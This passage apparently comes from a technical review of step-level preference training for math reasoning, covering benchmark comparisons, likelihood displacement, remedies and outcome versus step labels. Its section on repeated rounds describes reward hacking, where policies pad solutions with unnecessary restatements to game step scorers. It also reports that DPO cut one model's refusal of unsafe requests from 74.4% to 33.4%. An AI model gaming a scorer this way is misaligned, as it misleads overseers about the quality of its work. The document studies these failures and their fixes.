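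| Unpaired | KTO | 76.0 / 46.7 | 76.8 / 47.0 | 64.4 / 47.1 | 64.1 / 45.6 |
| Unpaired | PIPA-M | 79.1 / 51.0 | 78.2 / 51.8 | 74.8 / 52.8 | 74.2 / 53.1 |
| Unpaired | PIPA-N | 81.0 / 52.2 | 80.0 / 52.8 | 74.2 / 52.0 | 72.9 / 52.5 |

With PIPA, step labels raised the MATH score in all eight comparisons, by 0.9 points on average, and made no overall difference on GSM8K. They did not help with KTO. Wang and colleagues first tried the published Step-KTO loss and saw no improvement, then used ordinary KTO but blocked the gradient on correct steps in wrong solutions. The KTO results with step labels appear to come from this masked version, and they differ from those with answer labels by between −1.4 and +0.8 points. Masking fixed a known flaw but had no measurable benefit. Wang and colleagues' version of Step-DPO applies the same masking to pairs of complete solutions, not sibling steps, so its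 equally flat results provide little evidence about DPO on sibling steps.

The labelling rule may explain why masking achieved so little. In a wrong solution, a step counts as correct only if its value, on a scale from −1 to 1, is at least 0.5. The correct sale price in the shirt example has a success rate of 5/8, which gives it a value of 0.25. The rule would label this step wrong, and training would keep lowering its probability.

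The output head seems to account for much of PIPA's advantage. Fixing its estimate at 0.5 cut PIPA-M's scores with the DeepSeek model from 78.2% to 73.5% on GSM8K and from 51.8% to 47.9% on MATH. On MATH, that removes most of PIPA-M's lead over KTO. This result offers some support for giving each prefix its own standard, as a value-based reference point in KTO would.

The Qwen results need to be read more cautiously. Every MATH score is below 54%, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 72.8% on a 500-problem subset. The initial fine-tuning, on solutions written by DeepSeek-based models, probably damaged the model, so the later losses may differ mainly in how much of that damage they undo.

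### Why the rankings differ

Whether DPO or KTO performs better depends on the benchmark in GPO's experiments and on the model in PIPA's. The two losses tie on emotional support, and DPO performs much better on retrieval.

Learning rates probably explain part of this. Wang and colleagues tried three rates for every method, and with the DeepSeek model they chose a rate for KTO that was 100 times the one for DPO. Using the same rate for every method can therefore favor one of them, yet GPO's experiments on MATH did this for DPO, KTO and ORPO, and the emotional-support study copied its general settings from DPO. *PRO-Step* used a different rate for KTO, but a lower one.

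The rule for making labels matters too. Zhao and colleagues used a fixed threshold, so when they split a pair, the preferred reply was good by their measure and the rejected one was bad. KTO needs labels like these, and it matched DPO in their experiments. A ranking of sibling steps gives KTO much less information, since the worse of two good steps is labeled "undesirable". If the appendix of *PRO-Step* describes the run correctly, this could explain much of KTO's poor result.

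None of the four studies is a good test of the main strengths of KTO or ORPO. Three gave KTO only the data that could form pairs. PIPA's unpaired runs added the surplus wrong solutions, which barely changed KTO's scores, but KTO already had enough wrong solutions. The studies that include ORPO started from models that already followed instructions, so they could not measure what ORPO saves by merging fine-tuning with preference training.

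### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

The three losses can be compared fairly in two ways, but these conflict, so an experiment would have to test them separately. One way is to hold the data fixed, training a model with each loss on steps from the same search trees, with values from the same rollouts. DPO and ORPO would use pairs of sibling steps. KTO would use each step once, labelled good if its value is above that of its prefix and bad if it is below, so that no step has both labels.

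The other comparison gives each loss the same number of generated tokens and the same amount of judging, but allows the data to be collected in whatever way suits that loss. For KTO, this could mean labeling every step of many independent solutions, while DPO and ORPO could use fewer problems with more branches. KTO could perform worse on fixed data and still perform better in this comparison, which matters more to a developer with a budget.

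In both cases, every loss would need its own search over learning rates and over $\beta$ or $\lambda$, scored on problems outside the final test. Each would also need a control run with outcome labels on the same solutions, since otherwise a gain from the loss could be mistaken for a gain from the step signal. ORPO should be tested from both a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one.

The test sets would have to be large. On 500 questions with scores near 50%, the difference between two models has a standard error of up to 3 points, which is as large as many of the gaps between losses in these studies. The full MATH test, with 5,000 questions, reduces this to about 1 point. Several training runs per loss would still be necessary, because a larger test doesn't reduce the variation between runs.

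## Stability: falling likelihoods, overfitting and gamed scores

When *PRO-Step* trained on rewritten steps, the DPO loss fell further than before, but accuracy dropped by more than ten points. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, so it can be equally low whether the policy has learned to write the good step or only to avoid the bad one.

### How a good step can lose probability

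Training on the two tax steps could end in either of the last two rows of this table, which use $\beta=0.1$.

| Policy | Log-probability, good step | Log-probability, bad step | Probability, good step | Probability, bad step | Probability, all other steps | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −1.5 | −2.0 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.693 |
| Good step gains | −1.1 | −2.4 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.654 |
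| Both steps lose | −1.8 | −3.2 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.649 |

The last policy has the lowest loss, although it generates the good step less often than before training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues named this effect "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They call it benign if the probability moves to texts as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

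The chance of reaching a correct total from the sale price starts at 62.5%. If the step values stay the same and the other steps all gain probability in proportion, the last policy succeeds 66% of the time, almost as often as the middle one at 67%. If the whole gain goes to steps that never succeed, its success rate falls to 56%.

The problem is common. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected replies fell on test data after DPO.

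The gradients explain how both steps can lose. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. To first order, as in the analysis in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), one DPO update changes them in proportion to

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(a_w\mid s)\propto\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l,\qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(a_l\mid s)\propto g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2$$

Suppose $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. Their inner product is 1.6, so the changes are −0.6 for the good step and −2.4 for the bad one. The gap widens by 1.8 even though the good step becomes less likely. Small updates in these proportions lead from the first row of the table to the last.

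Displacement, in which the preferred step loses probability, requires a longer gradient for the rejected step than for the preferred one. This is likely when the policy already assigns the preferred step a high probability, because the log-probability of a nearly certain token barely changes with training. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers puts the policy in this state. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports that preferred solutions lost probability under DPO, especially after such fine-tuning.

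### Are sibling steps too similar?

*Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) linked displacement to pairs with a small edit distance, where changing a few tokens turns one text into the other. If two steps differ only in one number, their gradients cancel before the number and nearly cancel over the identical words after it. For example, the policy might give the next word, "dollars", a probability of 0.95 after the right number and 0.90 after the wrong one. The gradient from the right step then pushes the score of "dollars" up by 0.05, and the gradient from the wrong step pushes it down by 0.10. If the model treats the two contexts alike, "dollars" becomes less likely after the right number too.

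Razin and colleagues found that edit distance was a poor guide in practice. They sorted pairs from chat datasets by several measures of similarity, trained on groups of 512, and tracked the preferred replies. Edit distance did not predict which groups would lose probability. A measure based on the model's internal representations did, for every model they tested. They call it the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

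$$\mathrm{CHES}(a_w,a_l)=\Big\langle\sum_k h_k^w,\;\sum_k h_k^l\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_k h_k^w\Big\|^2$$

Here $h_k$ is the representation from which the model predicts the $k$-th token. A higher score means more displacement.

A toy calculation shows what this implies for sibling steps. Suppose every representation has length 1, any two different representations have an inner product of 0.5, and the preferred step has 10 tokens.

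| Rejected step | CHES |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens, different from the first word | −4.5 |
| 10 tokens, different only in the eighth | −1 |
| 12 tokens, different from the first word | +5.5 |

Changing only the number brings the score closer to zero, so the pair does less to raise the good step's likelihood. Two extra tokens in the rejected step raise the score much more. Razin and colleagues saw the same length effect in real data, where over 99% of the products for one model were positive. Sibling steps are therefore not necessarily too similar in this sense, and matching their lengths may matter more than avoiding shared words.

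However, two siblings have identical contexts at the token where they first differ. Razin and colleagues tested the simplest version of this case by training models on one prompt with one-word answers. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten runs. Most of the lost probability went to other spellings of "yes", which is harmless. Training the smaller OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and made "Yes" much more likely.

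Training moves the internal representation along the difference between the two tokens' output vectors. Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" removes much of the negative meaning they share, and the remainder can favour a token with the opposite meaning. Subtracting the vector for "4" from the vector for "3" might likewise remove much of what makes either a plausible amount of tax. None of these studies measured displacement on sibling steps in mathematics, but a developer can easily check for it by recording the log-probability of the good steps during training.

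Another experiment by Razin and colleagues points to a risk in training on pairs that differ only slightly in quality. They trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of replies that the models had written themselves. In over 70% of the pairs, both replies were refusals. DPO reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores prevented the drop. For step-level data, the same filter would leave only 500 of Step-DPO's 10,000 pairs. Requiring a large value gap between sibling steps would discard fewer pairs, but the model can still represent two steps similarly when their values are very different.

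In *Marco-o1 v2*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also try to reduce overlap. They take pairs of complete solutions from search trees, choose those with the shortest shared openings, and mask the shared tokens out of the loss. The masking should make no difference in ordinary DPO, because those tokens already cancel. Choosing pairs that diverge early does change the training data, but it loses the precise comparison of one step with another.

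### Remedies for displacement

The most direct remedy adds a term that rewards the preferred text for being likely. Pang and colleagues add the fine-tuning loss, divided by the length of the solution:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

They trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on pairs of right and wrong solutions to GSM8K problems. Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 61.8% with DPO alone and to 73.1% with the extra term at $\alpha=1$. Fine-tuning first and then running DPO gave only 60.3%, so the term has to be included during preference training. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), Llama's developers added a similar term.

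Dividing by length makes this remedy much stronger for single steps than for full solutions. At the start of training with $\beta=0.1$, DPO pushes the log-likelihood of the preferred text up and that of the rejected text down, each with a coefficient of 0.05. The extra term adds 0.1 to the upward push for a 10-token step but only 0.005 for a 200-token solution. In the gradient example, the good step would now become more likely, but a good 200-token solution with the same gradients would still become less likely at first. DPO's push fades as the gap between the preferred and rejected text widens, while the extra term keeps its strength, so the longer solution could recover later.

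ORPO's loss includes a fine-tuning term. For the 10-token tax steps at $\lambda=0.1$, the total coefficient is 0.129 on the good step and 0.014 on the bad one. The good step would lose probability only if $g_w\cdot g_l$ were more than nine times $\|g_w\|^2$, compared with 1.6 times in the example. Razin and colleagues left both ORPO and KTO to future work, so this calculation still needs to be confirmed by experiment.

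DPO-Positive, the method from *Smaug*, uses the reference model as a floor. In the form given by Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025), in *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(z-\lambda\max\Big(0,\;\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\Big)\Big)$$

where $z$ is DPO's implicit reward gap. The penalty applies only when the preferred text is less likely than it was under the reference model. At the Bielik team's settings of $\beta=0.05$ and $\lambda=2.5$, the policy that lost both tax steps has a loss of 1.11 and the one that gained the good step has a loss of 0.67, so the ranking is now right. Below the floor, the loss pushes the preferred text up 51 times as hard as it pushes the rejected one down. Ociepa and colleagues tried DPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO for their Polish-language model before settling on DPO-Positive, but their goal was mostly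 better style.

Ordinary DPO has a reference model too, but no such floor. Adding the same amount to both log-ratios leaves its loss unchanged. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, trace this to an incomplete regulariser. They show that DPO over all possible answers has the same gradient as

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_y\big[s(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\Big(\mathrm{Bern}\big(\tfrac12\big)\,\Big\|\,\mathrm{Bern}\big(\sigma(\hat r_\theta(y_1)-\hat r_\theta(y_2))\big)\Big)\Big]$$

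where $s(y)$ is the share of comparisons that an answer wins, minus one half, and $\mathrm{Bern}(p)$ is a yes-or-no event with probability $p$. The second term uses no labels and pulls all implicit rewards towards each other. Over every possible answer, it keeps the policy near the reference model. In practice DPO computes it only for the two labelled answers, so it limits their gap but not their common level.

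Their method, PRO, restores the missing part by treating all unlabelled answers as one extra answer, which has whatever probability the labelled ones leave over. It then compares each labelled answer with this extra one, counting each side as winning half the time. With one pair per question, the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers settle about 0.76 above and 0.76 below the extra answer's reward. PRO therefore has a finite optimum even with fixed labels, but the gap between the pair's rewards is the same whether the two steps differ a little or a lot in value.

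Whole answers are so improbable that the extra answer has a probability near 1, and Guo and colleagues set its implicit reward to zero. That would be wrong for short steps, as in the shirt example, where the probability of all other steps rises from 0.64 to 0.79. The exact reward is easy to compute, but at $\beta=0.1$ the regulariser is very weak. Its coefficient on the good step's implicit reward is about 0.01, compared with 0.48 from the preference term. Step-level PRO would probably need a larger $\beta$ or a heavier regulariser.

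In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) reach a similar diagnosis by proving that DPO's loss also follows from an objective that penalizes changes in probability only for answers in the dataset. If some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the best policy under that objective gives every answer in the dataset at most 37% of its original probability.

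SquaredPO, an alternative to DPO, divides $\beta$ by the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, so the measured gap grows very quickly as the rejected text loses probability. If the good step's log-probability stays the same, SquaredPO reaches a fitted preference of 90% once the bad step's log-probability has fallen by about 2.3, whereas DPO needs a fall of 22. In summarization tests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

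KTO treats good and bad texts separately, but this offers less protection than it suggests. If a good and a bad sibling both appear in a batch with equal weights, their combined gradient at the start of training points in the same direction as DPO's. Later, KTO's value function saturates, which weakens the push on bad steps that have lost a lot of probability, but also on good texts that have. Guo and colleagues suspect the weaker push on good texts is why KTO more than doubled the length of their model's replies, from 114 to 236, while its win rate fell by 6.6%. Short steps rarely move far enough to saturate the value function at $\beta=0.1$, so both effects should be small for them.

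The scarcity of bad steps seems less worrying. When Guo and colleagues discarded 99% of the undesirable replies and reweighted the rest, KTO still reached a win rate of 48.3%. Discarding 99% of the desirable replies instead gave a win rate of 22.6% and made the model repeat meaningless tokens.

The table compares the standard losses on short steps, with the shared steps in the prompt.

| Failure | DPO | KTO | ORPO |
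|---|---|---|---|
| Good step loses probability | Possible | Possible | Unlikely at $\lambda=0.1$ |
| Gap keeps growing on fixed labels | Yes | Yes, but the push fades after large changes | Yes, against the fine-tuning term |
| Wrong label keeps pushing the policy | Yes | Less, once the step is far from the reference point | Yes, and the fine-tuning term copies the mistake |
| Loss directly lowers earlier correct steps | No | No | No |

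### Overfitting the pairs

A bounded target keeps the gap between the two steps from growing indefinitely but does not prevent displacement, because both steps can lose probability while the gap meets its target. SVPO ties the gap to a value difference, and IPO aims for a fixed gap. Razin and colleagues observed displacement with IPO too. Conservative DPO, which Yin and colleagues use, assumes that a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, its loss is lowest at an implicit reward gap of 2.2, which limits overfitting but still allows both steps to lose probability.

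A simpler approach stops training on pairs that the policy already separates. *RePO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures the gap in average log-probability per token between a pair's two responses and sets the pair's gradient to zero once this gap passes a cutoff $\gamma$. The share of pairs with zero gradient rose from 48% to 58% between steps 200 and 400. Higher cutoffs kept widening the average gap, but the model's win rate on general instructions rose and then fell.

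Overfitting matters for step-level data because developers with only a few thousand expensive pairs are tempted to train on them for many epochs. Step-DPO trained for up to eight. SVPO's implicit reward was very accurate on its training pairs but poor on new ones, which is a reason to use performance on new problems, rather than the training loss, to decide when to stop training. A cutoff based on a per-token average would need care, since one wrong digit affects the average less as a step gets longer.

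Pairs can also interfere with each other. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a single update raised the probability of the preferred reply and its paraphrases but hardly affected unrelated replies. This spillover can help a correct step generalise to new wording. It could also do harm, because "add 4 dollars of tax" is wrong for the discounted shirt but right for one at full price. A dataset made up mostly of discount problems may teach the policy to avoid the phrase even where it is right.

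### Values that go out of date

A step value describes what a particular policy is likely to do next, so it starts to become outdated once training changes that policy. In the shirt example, after the policy learns to favour the right tax, it succeeds from the sale price 67% of the time instead of 62.5%, even if nothing changes after the tax step. The advantage of the right tax therefore falls from 0.25 to 0.20. A step with a value of 0.65 was slightly better than average before training and is now slightly worse, so a KTO label based on advantages would change from desirable to undesirable.

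Comparisons between siblings are more robust because a change in their shared prefix's value affects both equally. But the siblings' own values also change as the policy gets better at finishing solutions or repairing errors. Labels for local correctness stay true, although the policy learns little from pairs built on mistakes it no longer makes.

A related problem is that a fixed set of steps doesn't cover new mistakes that appear during training. Raheja and Pochhi describe a theoretical result that offline methods such as DPO need data covering the answers of every policy that training might produce, whereas online reinforcement learning only needs data covering those of the best policy. One hybrid method they describe keeps the DPO loss on old pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on the current policy's own text. This would take fairly little extra work in step-level training, because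 the new text needs no labels or rollouts.

Most methods instead train in rounds, and Pang and colleagues separated the effect of a new round from that of more data. One round on twice as many pairs gave 74.8% on GSM8K, while two ordinary rounds gave 78.0%. The third and fourth rounds reached 81.1% and 81.6%, so the benefit faded quickly on a fixed set of questions. These rounds used whole-solution labels, which are easy to renew because a program checks the answers. Renewing step values means running the rollouts again. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) avoids rollouts by having the model judge new steps before each cycle of step-level DPO. Online DPO, as *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) describes it, generates new pairs throughout training and ranks them with a reward model.

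Generating new pairs doesn't prevent likelihood displacement. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, two models trained on pairs they had written themselves, and both refused far less often afterward. In DPO-Positive, starting each round with a new reference model also resets the baseline for the penalty, so probability lost in one round isn't penalized in the next.

### How repeated rounds exploit a scorer

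Within one offline round, the labels are fixed before training begins, so the policy can't raise its score by writing something new. It can still learn the wrong pattern from the labels. Guo and colleagues' DPO model wrote increasingly long replies as its win rate fell, although no reward model was involved.

When a scorer labels new steps in every round, the effects of its mistakes accumulate. Suppose it rates restatements of the sale price 0.1 too high. If labels are sampled from the Bradley-Terry model and $\beta=0.1$, one round of step-level DPO makes a restatement 2.7 times as likely relative to an equally good step. Three rounds make it 20 times as likely if each round uses the previous policy as its reference model. If the higher-scored step is instead always labeled as preferred, the restatement wins every comparison, and the DPO loss sets no limit on how much its relative likelihood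 can grow.

The clearest evidence of this kind of gaming comes from online reinforcement learning, where the policy earns rewards for new solutions throughout training. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) added rewards from learned scorers to a reward for correct final answers. Some scorers that were good at choosing among finished solutions led to worse training results than using the final-answer reward alone. The policy had learned to repeat correct but unnecessary steps.

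When step scores are added up, padding a solution raises its total. Gao and colleagues tried two corrections. Clip subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, so any step above the threshold adds nothing to the total. Delta rewards the difference between neighbouring scores, so most of the terms cancel in the sum, much as advantages do. Both put an upper limit on how much a solution can raise its total by getting longer.

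*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) introduced PURE, which replaces the sum with the lowest score among a step and those that follow. Restatements then add nothing, and good steps can't offset a bad one. In the paper's reinforcement learning experiments, training on summed scores collapsed almost immediately. Training with the minimum matched the accuracy achieved with rewards for correct final answers, in about 30% as many training steps. Also checking final answers on a tenth of the problems reduced gaming further and produced the paper's best model.

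Offline methods that compare sibling steps don't sum scores, so they avoid the simplest form of padding, which is adding steps to raise the total. But a restatement can still win a comparison if the scorer rates it safer than a real calculation. KTO with correctness labels comes closer to the summing problem, because each correct restatement counts as another desirable example.

SAPO, which pairs solutions for ORPO by their average step scores, is also vulnerable to padding. A solution with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 averages 0.63, and adding three restatements scored at 0.9 raises the average to 0.77, while the minimum stays at 0.1. Choosing pairs by the minimum would therefore be a natural change if the scores measure correctness. With step values, however, it could penalize flawless solutions to hard problems, because the value may be only 0.2 after a good first step, which would limit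 the whole solution's score to 0.2 at most.

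## When step signals add something to outcome labels

When a program can check final answers, outcome labels are easy to produce and hard to game. Step labels take more work to produce, and a policy can learn to exploit the scorer that supplies them. Advocates of step labels argue that solutions have become long, one label per solution is sparse feedback, and a right answer can rest on wrong reasoning.

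Length and sparsity make outcome labels less efficient, though more solutions could in principle make up for this. Unsound reasoning remains a problem however many solutions there are, because an outcome label rewards it whenever the answer is right.

### The first careful comparison

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared outcome and step feedback on GSM8K, using a 70-billion-parameter model. They fine-tuned the model on its own solutions that reached the right answer for outcome feedback, and on solutions written by people for step feedback. They also trained one scorer on final answers and another on human step labels.

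At test time the model generated 96 solutions per problem, and a majority vote or a scorer chose among them. Annotators then checked the steps of 200 solutions from each model that had reached the right answer.

| Training solutions | Choice among 96 | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a flawed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own, with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
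| Own, with right answers | Scorer trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Own, picked by a scorer trained on answers | Scorer trained on answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human | Scorer trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human | Scorer trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

With a majority vote, training on steps and training on final answers led to about the same number of wrong answers, but training on final answers left many more flawed steps. That 8.4-point gap is a little over two standard errors, and the annotators often disagreed about what counted as a flaw. In one solution with the right answer, the model wrote that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day", which makes no sense in English, although the arithmetic is correct.

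Imitating human solutions is different from learning from step labels, though. The last two rows test the labels directly, since they use the same policy and differ only in the scorer. The step scorer led to about nine fewer wrong answers out of 1,319 and about two fewer flawed solutions out of 200. These differences are negligible, although the step scorer had only 1,560 labelled solutions for training.

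The scorer trained on final answers had apparently learned to check steps anyway. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer.

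One of the paper's training runs resembles step-level DPO. The policy wrote 96 candidates for each next step, the step scorer picked the best, and the policy trained on the result. Without voting, this model got 34.4% of the answers wrong. A model trained on whole solutions picked by the outcome scorer got 31.2% wrong.

Step labels help more on harder problems. On MATH, Lightman and colleagues' scorer trained on step labels did about 8% better than one trained on outcomes, according to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Solutions that reach the right answer through flawed steps are also far more common on MATH than on GSM8K.

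*The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) argues that step supervision works by ruling out shortcuts as well as by giving denser feedback. If so, it should mainly improve the soundness of the reasoning. The 2022 results with human solutions fit that prediction, but the Step-KTO results do not, because Step-KTO's solutions contained flawed steps almost as often as plain KTO's.

### How many solutions outcome labels need

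A theoretical result from 2025 challenges the argument from sparsity. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, consider a fixed dataset of runs with $H$ steps each. Every step $a$ taken in a state $s$ earns some reward, but the outcome data records only the total $R$. Their method looks for step rewards whose sums match the recorded totals:

$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r}\sum_{\text{runs}}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h)-R\Big)^2$$

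Errors in this fit could cancel. For example, rating one step 0.2 too high and the next 0.2 too low still gives the right total. The proof limits such errors using the fact that many runs pass through the same state. If those runs arrive by different routes and continue in different ways, the continuations cannot all cancel an error on one route.

With $N$ runs and a finite set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions that contains the true one, the fitted rewards misjudge any policy $\pi$ by at most about

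$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\log|\mathcal{R}|}{N}},\qquad C=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s_h,a_h)}{d^{\mathrm{data}}(s_h,a_h)}$$

where $d$ is the probability of reaching a state and taking a given step there. The coefficient $C$ is the coverage assumption. It is small if the old data contains everything that the new policy does reasonably often. Standard guarantees for data with step rewards depend on the same coefficient, so outcome data is no harder to learn from, apart from a factor that grows as a power of $H$.

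This result is less useful for language models, because the state is all the text so far and two solutions almost never share a state again after their wording differs. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that $C$ then becomes a ratio of probabilities for whole answers. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to write each of 20 steps, $C$ is about a million. For a robot that can reach the same position by many routes, $C$ might stay near 2. The two kinds of data remain formally equivalent for language models, but the bound is too loose to show how many solutions would be needed with either kind.

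On a maths problem where only the final answer earns a reward, the true reward of every earlier step is zero, so step rewards would add no information to outcome data. The labels that step-level methods use, such as human correctness labels and values from rollouts, do add information, but the main theorem does not cover them.

The paper also proves that using the advantage under any policy as the step reward doesn't change which policy is best. Using the step value instead can change the best policy. In one constructed problem, a policy that maximises summed values loses at least a third of the highest possible reward. This strengthens the case for using advantages in methods that add up step rewards.

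The main theorem does not apply to online training, where the policy generates new data as it learns. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that outcome feedback is enough for efficient learning in this setting if some fixed distribution of steps would cover every policy under consideration. But it also gives a two-step problem in which outcome feedback needs a number of samples exponential in $d$, the number of reward parameters, while step feedback needs roughly $d^2$.

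### Early steps in long solutions

Outcome labels become less useful for judging early steps as solutions get longer. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) quantifies this with a model in which each later step preserves only a fraction $\eta$ of the information that distinguishes a good earlier step from a bad one. The number of solutions needed to judge a step therefore grows by a factor of $1/\eta$ with every step that follows it. At $\eta=0.85$, 20 further steps multiply that number by 26, and 100 multiply it by about 11 million.

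In Emadi's manufacturing example, 10,000 final inspections are enough to judge stages up to about 47 steps before the end when $\eta=0.85$, and up to 72 steps when $\eta=0.9$. Extra rollouts help only a little, because their results are correlated. If the correlation between two rollouts is $\rho$, no number of them can give more information than $1/\rho$ independent ones.

How much this matters depends on why the information fades. One reason may be that the model usually repairs its early mistakes. The final answer then contains little information about them, and avoiding them would hardly improve accuracy. A developer who cares only about final answers therefore loses little by ignoring such steps.

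The other possibility is that almost every attempt fails. Suppose a model cannot repair errors and gets each of the 20 remaining steps right 80% of the time. Even after a perfect early step, it reaches the right answer only about 1% of the time. The step matters a great deal, but eight rollouts from it would all fail 91% of the time, which makes rollouts nearly as uninformative as outcome labels. A judge or a person who can read the step has an advantage here. The argument from length is therefore strongest for correctness labels on problems that the policy rarely solves.

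### Step rewards inside GRPO

Outcome labels also contain more information about steps than they seem to. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each question, gives every token of an answer the same credit. This credit is the answer's reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves that when answers in the group begin with the same tokens, this is equivalent to rewarding steps separately.

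In a hypothetical set of eight solutions to the shirt problem, all eight find the sale price in the same words. Four then add 3 dollars of tax in the same words, and three of these reach the correct answer, 66. The other four add 4 dollars, and none reaches 66. The average reward is 3/8, so before the division, each right answer gets a credit of +0.625 and each wrong one gets −0.375.

| Shared text | Right answers | Wrong answers | Sum of credits |
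|---|---|---|---|
| The sale price is 30 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Add tax of 3 | 3 | 1 | +1.5 |
| Add tax of 4 | 0 | 4 | −1.5 |

Training does not push the shared sale price in either direction, and it pushes the two tax steps in opposite directions. Each sum equals the number of answers that share the text times the difference between their average reward and the group's. The average reward of the answers that share a step estimates that step's value from rollouts, and GRPO gets this estimate without extra sampling. The proof assumes that training updates the policy once per batch and weights all tokens equally.

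Sullivan and Koller found at least two answers with the same opening in 99.8% of groups of six and in every group of 36. Two answers count even if they share only their first word, so these figures don't imply much overlap. But the shared portion grew sharply as training made the answers more alike.

They also found that GRPO can lower the probability of an opening that leads to the best answer in a group. Suppose three answers share an opening and earn rewards of 1, 0 and 0, in a group that averages 0.42. The opening's average reward is 0.33, so GRPO lowers its probability, and the effect is tripled because three answers share it. To reduce this effect, they divide each token's contribution by the number of answers that share the text up to that point. For a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model without a KL penalty, this raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 48.4% to 55.8%. With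 a penalty, the gain was smaller, from 53.9% to 57.4%. A small Llama model gained 1.6 points in one setting and lost 0.2 in the other.

Whole-answer KTO behaves much like GRPO in this respect when it trains on all of the policy's own solutions. Explicit step values from rollouts therefore mostly add precision to estimates that outcome training already makes. GRPO has only one sample for text that appears in only one answer, whereas a developer can sample as many rollouts as needed from a prefix that seems important.

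### A case against intervening on steps

*Beyond Sharpening* (Fan, November 2026; not the Fan behind TIPS) is the most direct criticism of step-level methods. It classifies a model's errors by what would remove them. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH-500, before and after 150 steps of GRPO.

| Kind of error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A lower sampling temperature removes it | 12.7% | 4.3% |
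| A majority vote over 16 answers removes it | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| The right answer appears among the 16 but loses the vote | 15.6% | 16.8% |
| The right answer never appears among the 16 | 16.4% | 16.4% |

All the improvement came from correcting errors that can be fixed without knowing the right answer. GRPO made the model's most common answers even more common, whether they were right or wrong. Fan tested on several models whether finer-grained credit would recover right answers that lose the vote, and concludes that it does not.

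Part of the case for step signals is that nobody can tell in advance which steps will matter. Signals such as the model's uncertainty and its internal representations identified key steps with scores of 0.51 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and Fan considers 0.75 the minimum for practical use. This is a serious obstacle to steering a model while it writes, but not to offline preference training, where steps are labeled after they are written. Once the content of the step was available, the score rose to 0.79 for Qwen3 and 0.70 for Llama.

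Another finding even supports training on sibling steps. Among continuations of the same prefix, Fan compared those that succeeded at least 60% of the time with those that succeeded at most 20% of the time. The four non-reasoning models gave both kinds almost the same average log-probability, so preference pairs could train them to give the better continuation a higher probability.

Fan's evidence on tokens is also only weak evidence against step-level methods. It suggests that single tokens are too small a unit, but steps are closer in size to Fan's segments. Replacing the single token that turned a failed greedy solution into a correct one changed the success rate of sampled continuations by only −0.01 to +0.04. Success varied 1.5 to 3.9 times as much between segments as between tokens. A method that trained only on tokens where the text could branch scored 59.0% on MATH-500, against 64.1%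 for ordinary GRPO.

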